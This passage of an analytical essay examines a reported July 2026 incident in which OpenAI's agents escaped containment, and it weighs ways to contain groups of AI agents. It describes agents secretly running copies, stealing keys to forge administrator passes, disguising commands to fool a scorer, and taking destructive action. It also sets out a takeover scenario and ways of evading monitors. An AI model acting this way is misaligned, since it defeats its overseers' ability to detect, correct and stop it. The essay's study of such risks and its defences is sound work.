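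It is unclear whether many copies of one model can achieve more than a single copy with more time. Human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different skills, whereas today's AI teams often benefit only from working in parallel. But speed alone could make them formidable. A thousand human-level agents that divided a job perfectly could do in one day what would take one of them almost three years. In the month a government might need to respond, they could do more than 80 years of one agent's work. Few jobs divide that well, and some involve waiting for a factory or an experiment.

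Neither paper shows that a highly capable group would turn against people. The July attack is the best available evidence that one would. Ajeya Cotra, one of the attack's three outside investigators, gave a personal assessment shortly after their report appeared. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

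Cotra's scenario begins inside an AI company. Agents keep copies of themselves running without the company's knowledge and weaken the systems that should detect them. They recruit more capable models as the company develops them. Meanwhile the company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls how the company builds future AI systems. If governments and armies depend on those systems by then, the group may be able to seize power. In August 2026 Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

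The July agents had already done some of the things such a plan would require. They communicated without permission, built on the work of agents that had stopped running and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Cotra also reports that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised commands so that the record showed one action while the computer performed another. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, but the same trick could mislead a human investigator.

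However, the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. As Cotra acknowledges, they did not try very hard to hide from people. "Half of the way" is also an impression, because there is no scale for measuring the distance. The later steps could be much harder than the earlier ones, and they depend on people continuing to supply computers and hand over decisions. The attack is strong evidence that groups of agents can begin to behave in this way, but it is little help in predicting how far they would get.

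### Money, mistakes and slow institutions

Few criminals could afford a group of agents as large as the one that worked on Navier–Stokes. Criminals can avoid the cost up to a point by stealing access. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month on access stolen from paying customers, so the customers paid for it and the activity appeared to be theirs. A customer might overlook a few agents on a monthly bill, but would probably notice ten thousand. Falling prices will make larger attacks affordable, although Genewein and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders would both increase their use of AI. For example, an attacker still using 2026 models in 2031 would face defenders using the latest ones.

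Agents also make mistakes, which matter more for some plans than for others. A group trying to break into a network can fail a thousand times and still succeed if the defenders don't react, so having more agents helps. But more agents make it harder for a group to stay hidden, because every agent has to avoid mistakes every day. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of doing something that exposes the group, independently of the others. Ten agents would have a 93 per cent chance of staying hidden for a week, but 1,000 agents would have a chance of less than 0.1 per cent.

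That calculation assumes that somebody is watching the agents. The July agents made many careless errors and still went undiscovered for days. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes at the same time, so a large group would have fewer separate chances of being exposed than the calculation implies. Agents' unreliability hinders a long secret plan only if people monitor the agents and act on what they see.

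Some harm also requires work in the physical world. Lee cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that turning AI's advice into a biological weapon would still take specialist skill and laboratory work. Connecting agents to machines can reduce such obstacles. According to Lee, Russia-based developers used Claude to write software for attack drones that coordinate with one another, and loaded it onto real hardware for simulations.

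A broader reason for scepticism is that institutions change slowly. Genewein and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the possibility that even human-level AI will change society no more than the internet did, and slowly enough for people to adapt. In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on agents remaining weak. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

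Their case is strongest against growing dependence and the later steps of Cotra's scenario. A hospital or ministry that hands decisions to agents has to rewrite its procedures, settle who is liable and persuade its staff, which may take years. Tomašev and colleagues agree that a patchwork will form slowly if agents remain costly to set up and connect. Running a country is also open-ended, and no quick test shows whether a policy was right. If the gap persists, agents will be much better at breaking into a ministry than at doing its work.

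The argument that slow institutions protect society is much weaker for cyberattacks. Criminals can adopt new tools without institutional approval, and attackers of every kind began using agent teams within a year of the first reported campaign. Their targets have to go through organisational processes to change, and a hospital that takes months to replace an old system remains exposed during that time. Slow institutions could therefore delay the loss of human influence but make cyberattacks worse over the next few years.

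## Whether people could contain such a society

A society of agents runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. OpenAI switched off the main model behind the July attack within days of discovering what its agents had done. But it discovered this about 12 days after the message board started, and staff had let an earlier run continue despite an alarm. Agents that ran on many owners' computers, or did work that hospitals and banks relied on, would be harder to stop.

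### What agents need and who can take it away

Agents need computing power above all. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its staff shut down six programs started by agents, disabled 311 storage areas the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work by the attack's main model and closely related models. They had also locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July the company found one more version still running. Finding every known copy took nine days, even though OpenAI had never released any of these models.

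Agents also need credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, and the service that issued a credential can cancel it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Cancelling credentials is less effective if agents can make new ones. The July agents stole the key that one of OpenAI's services used to sign administrator passes, so they could forge a pass whenever they needed one. Companies can reduce this danger by granting agents fewer permissions. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents inside AI companies often have permissions similar to those of employees.

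The operator of a shared service can delete its messages or shut it down, but OpenAI's agents replaced their first message board within three days of losing it. They also stored files in a stranger's account with another company, so part of their organisation was outside OpenAI's systems.

The July agents needed no money, because OpenAI paid for their computing. A group that supported itself would have to pay for servers, and banks and payment companies can freeze accounts. It might avoid paying by stealing access to servers, as some criminals already do.

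The owners also have to be willing to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced the alarm of 27 June to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, then let the run continue. Continuing did OpenAI no harm that day, whereas stopping would have delayed research. Stopping agents becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on them. Hendrycks warns that agents could become so embedded in power grids and financial systems that people hesitate to deactivate them. If agents order a hospital's drugs and assign its beds, somebody has to do both by hand as soon as the agents stop.

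Agents might also set up groups that their owners don't know about. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of agents inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR concluded that agents at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", for example to acquire more computing power. The company might not know which of its computers to switch off.

### Removing members, leaders or channels

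The best way to disrupt a group depends on how it coordinates. The table gives the likely effects of three kinds of loss.

| What the group loses | Swarm | Hierarchy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its members, at random | Works more slowly | Loses contact with some branches | Works more slowly |
| Its coordinators | Has none to lose | Splits into separate branches | Slows until others take over |
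| Its shared channel | Stops coordinating | Continues if orders travel by direct message | Breaks up into small teams |

The July agents were a mixture of hierarchy and swarm. They carried on after their main coordinators stopped, and agents running on a different model later reused the keys that the July agents had stolen. The group's methods therefore outlasted its leaders and most of its members.

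Reducing the number of agents may not prevent a new group from forming. If each agent with an impossible task independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a message board, cutting their number from 10,000 to 1,000 still leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. If the remaining agents keep the same tasks and writable storage, responders should expect another board. They would do better to remove the storage or change the tasks.

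### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents from different owners should deal with one another inside a controlled market, separated from the open internet. They describe four layers of protection: the market's own rules, safety standards for each agent, human and automated oversight, and outside regulation.

Suppose the family planning a week in Lisbon hires a flat-finding agent in such a market. The agent can enter the market only if it has passed tests of its resistance to manipulation and its owner can stop it reliably. It has a digital identity that nobody can forge, registered to the letting company that owns it, and any helpers it creates are tied to the same company. Its registered role lets it search for flats but not look at the family's bank account. Before it takes on the job, it deposits a bond of perhaps 200 euros, because a fine couldn't be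 collected if the agent disappeared. If it books a flat that doesn't exist, an independent AI judge can award the bond to the family.

Other rules deal with harm to the market as a whole. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. A small charge on each message would discourage agents from flooding others with requests. At a tenth of a cent per message, 500 messages about Lisbon would cost 50 cents, while 10 million would cost 10,000 euros. If activity became dangerously fast, circuit breakers would slow particular agents or, in an emergency, pause everything that wasn't essential. Stopping an agent would also mean finding and stopping any work it had delegated.

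Layers are valuable if they fail independently. If each of the four layers stops 80 per cent of harmful attempts, only 0.16 per cent get past all of them (0.2⁴). If every layer has the same weakness, 20 per cent get through. Even with independent layers, a group that makes 1,000 separate attempts has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The market therefore also has to limit how often agents can try, for instance by excluding an agent after its first serious offence.

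The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but any means of doing so could also let them escape the market. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They suggest that people check important actions before agents take them, but acknowledge that there may be too many to check. If 10,000 agents each requested one approval an hour and each check took a minute, the checks would occupy 167 people working without a break. The researchers recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses, where people can learn which actions need checking.

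Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so agents with fewer checks might win customers. Certificates could help if customers were willing to pay more for certified agents, and insurers could charge the owners of risky agents higher premiums. The market would need a central registry, which a powerful company or the agents themselves might take over. Tomašev and colleagues leave this problem largely open. Spreading control among several bodies would make a takeover harder but might also slow down an emergency stop.

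Rules for a market don't bind agents that stay outside it. The July agents were supposed to be isolated, and they used real people's credentials, so an identity check might have led investigators to an innocent account holder. Honest services could still refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would leave outsiders with fewer partners and tools. The blog post *When "Agentic" Goes Rogue* (2026) is more optimistic about design. It blames the dangers on launching many loosely constrained agents and expecting coordination to emerge, and recommends the explicit structures that researchers developed before language models. These would help companies that want their agents to cooperate, but they are less relevant to the July attack, in which OpenAI wanted no cooperation.

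### A Leviathan of agents and people

Hendrycks proposes that well-behaved AI agents join forces against the others. The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together to restrain would-be tyrants. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons helped because they let a weak person threaten a strong one. Hendrycks calls the AI version a Leviathan, after Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Its members, including people, would give up some freedom in exchange for protection.

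Agents in an alliance might, for example, warn one another about an agent that steals credentials, refuse to trade with it and deny it computing power. The alliance has to be stronger than the agent it opposes. If one agent is as powerful as 40 ordinary agents and there are 99 of those, at least 41 must cooperate to outweigh it. If it is as powerful as 100 of them, the alliance fails even if all 99 join. Hendrycks points out that wealth among people is often concentrated in this way, so power among AI agents might be as well.

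Agents' ability to cooperate would be catastrophic if they used it against people. Hendrycks therefore wants the alliance of agents to depend on humans, and compares the relationship to that of corals and the algae living inside them. The coral provides shelter, and the algae pass on to the coral up to 90 per cent of the organic material they produce. But people may have little to offer advanced agents. Designers could build in a dependence on human wellbeing, but Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that escape it. Even so, a group of agents with different goals may be less dangerous than one powerful agent that nobody can restrain.

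The July attack only slightly supports the proposal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But they did not organise against the attackers, and no agent told a human. Nearly all the agents on the board ran on one model, so the agents best placed to enforce rules had much the same faults as the agents breaking them. A Leviathan would need members with different training as well as different goals.

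### Limiting the size of groups

Governments could also outlaw groups of agents that are too large for people to follow. *Challenges in Managing AI Agent Swarms*, a personal note on developing software with agents, describes how a user has time to think about the next step when running one agent, but struggles to make decisions fast enough when running several, or ten or more.

A limit of ten would be somewhat arbitrary, because the workload depends on the task. If each agent needs a three-minute decision every half hour, ten agents take up all of one person's time. If each needs one every five hours, the same person can manage 100. If a law instead required one supervisor for every ten agents, the group that settled the Navier–Stokes problem would have needed 1,000 people on duty throughout its 88-hour run. Such a rule would make some valuable research impractical, though probably not most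 of it, since single agents produced nearly all of OpenAI's other mathematical results.

A group is also hard to define. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in July and intended each to work alone, so on paper it had no groups. A company could also split 10,000 agents into 1,000 teams of ten that leave notes for one another. A better rule might limit how many agents can write to the same storage. If OpenAI had given every ten agents their own copy of the software service, each message could have reached only nine others unless the agents broke through the barriers between copies. Running 1,000 copies of a service costs more than running one, but it gives up much less than banning large projects would.

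### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI moved risky code into more strongly isolated environments, with two separate barriers between each one and the network. It also gave staff a clearer emergency rule, under which they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to control of several clusters, so a pause that quick could have prevented much of the damage. Under this rule, the staff who let the June test continue would have needed evidence that the alert was false.

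OpenAI now also rewards models in training for recognising that a task is broken and asking for help or stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The company paused one type of training on its newest models while it improved security. In late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, which OpenAI described as a significant cost.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary safeguards reduce the danger. In early experiments, agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. If about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. This estimate is rough, and the number might have fallen further because fewer attackers would have recruited fewer others. But even seven agents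 could find a stolen password and share it with the rest.

OpenAI carried out these experiments itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. The outside investigators did not examine the company's planned repairs, as they state at the opening of their report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). METR warned in October 2026 that monitoring is also becoming harder because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.

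### Investigations and laws

On 28 July METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review, thorough investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to find out whether copies of a model colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training caused the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove part of the data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changes.

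The outside investigation of the July attack left out several of these questions. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents. This body could publish its conclusions without exposing trade secrets, a risk companies may object to. A more serious drawback is that investigations begin only after something has gone wrong. Hendrycks credits aviation regulation with helping to reduce deaths on American commercial flights by 95 per cent in 20 years, but notes that many of its rules followed fatal crashes. If AI rules were developed the same way, society might not be able to recover from the first disaster.

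American authorities have started to demand information. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted what the outside investigators could see. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general also asked for details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

Members of Congress have also proposed emergency powers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines such a scenario as a model taking a risky action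 that its developer did not intend.

The July attack fits that definition, but some dangerous groups of agents would not fit it. If agents from five companies push up prices together while each does what its developer intended, no model is out of control in the bill's sense. A group of cheap specialist agents might also contain no system powerful enough for the law to cover. Congress could add a power to restrict the connections between agents, though officials would then have to decide which connections to restrict.

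A shutdown order could itself cause harm if hospitals were using the model. The bill also requires developers to be able to slow or suspend a system, so officials could try a milder measure first. In September, John Kennedy tried to advance a separate AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so its failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

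Other proposals would have outsiders check AI systems before an emergency. Six members of the House want auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce to examine the security of the most powerful models, according to a news report reposted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office. California's legislature has advanced a bill on independent verification organisations, according to the think tank CSIS in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent checks would also help insurers judge the risk of catastrophe, which they can't do well while most of the expertise is inside AI companies. Auditors may be lenient if the companies they examine choose and pay them. The government would have some leverage over auditors because it could withdraw their accreditation. But an audit of one company's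 models would not show how those models behave with another company's agents.

### Other developers and models that anyone can copy

A company that adopts strict safeguards may lose business to one that doesn't. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state lawmakers called for an industry-wide pact in September 2026 for this reason. A voluntary pact does least to restrain the companies least interested in safety, and a national law does not bind developers abroad. Hendrycks favours international agreements, as do Tomašev and colleagues. Hendrycks points out that rival governments have cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but software is much easier to copy and hide than a nuclear weapon.

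Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to control. OpenAI could lock away the July model's weights because nobody outside the company had a copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove safeguards or ignore a shutdown order. OpenAI expects open models to match the July agents' abilities soon. Banning the release of open models would keep new ones from small companies, researchers and defenders, and wouldn't affect copies people already have.

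Those copies still need computers, and a group of 10,000 agents probably needs rented servers for now. A cloud company can cut off a customer if it knows what the customer is doing. This safeguard will probably weaken as computing gets cheaper, because more people will be able to run a large group on their own machines.
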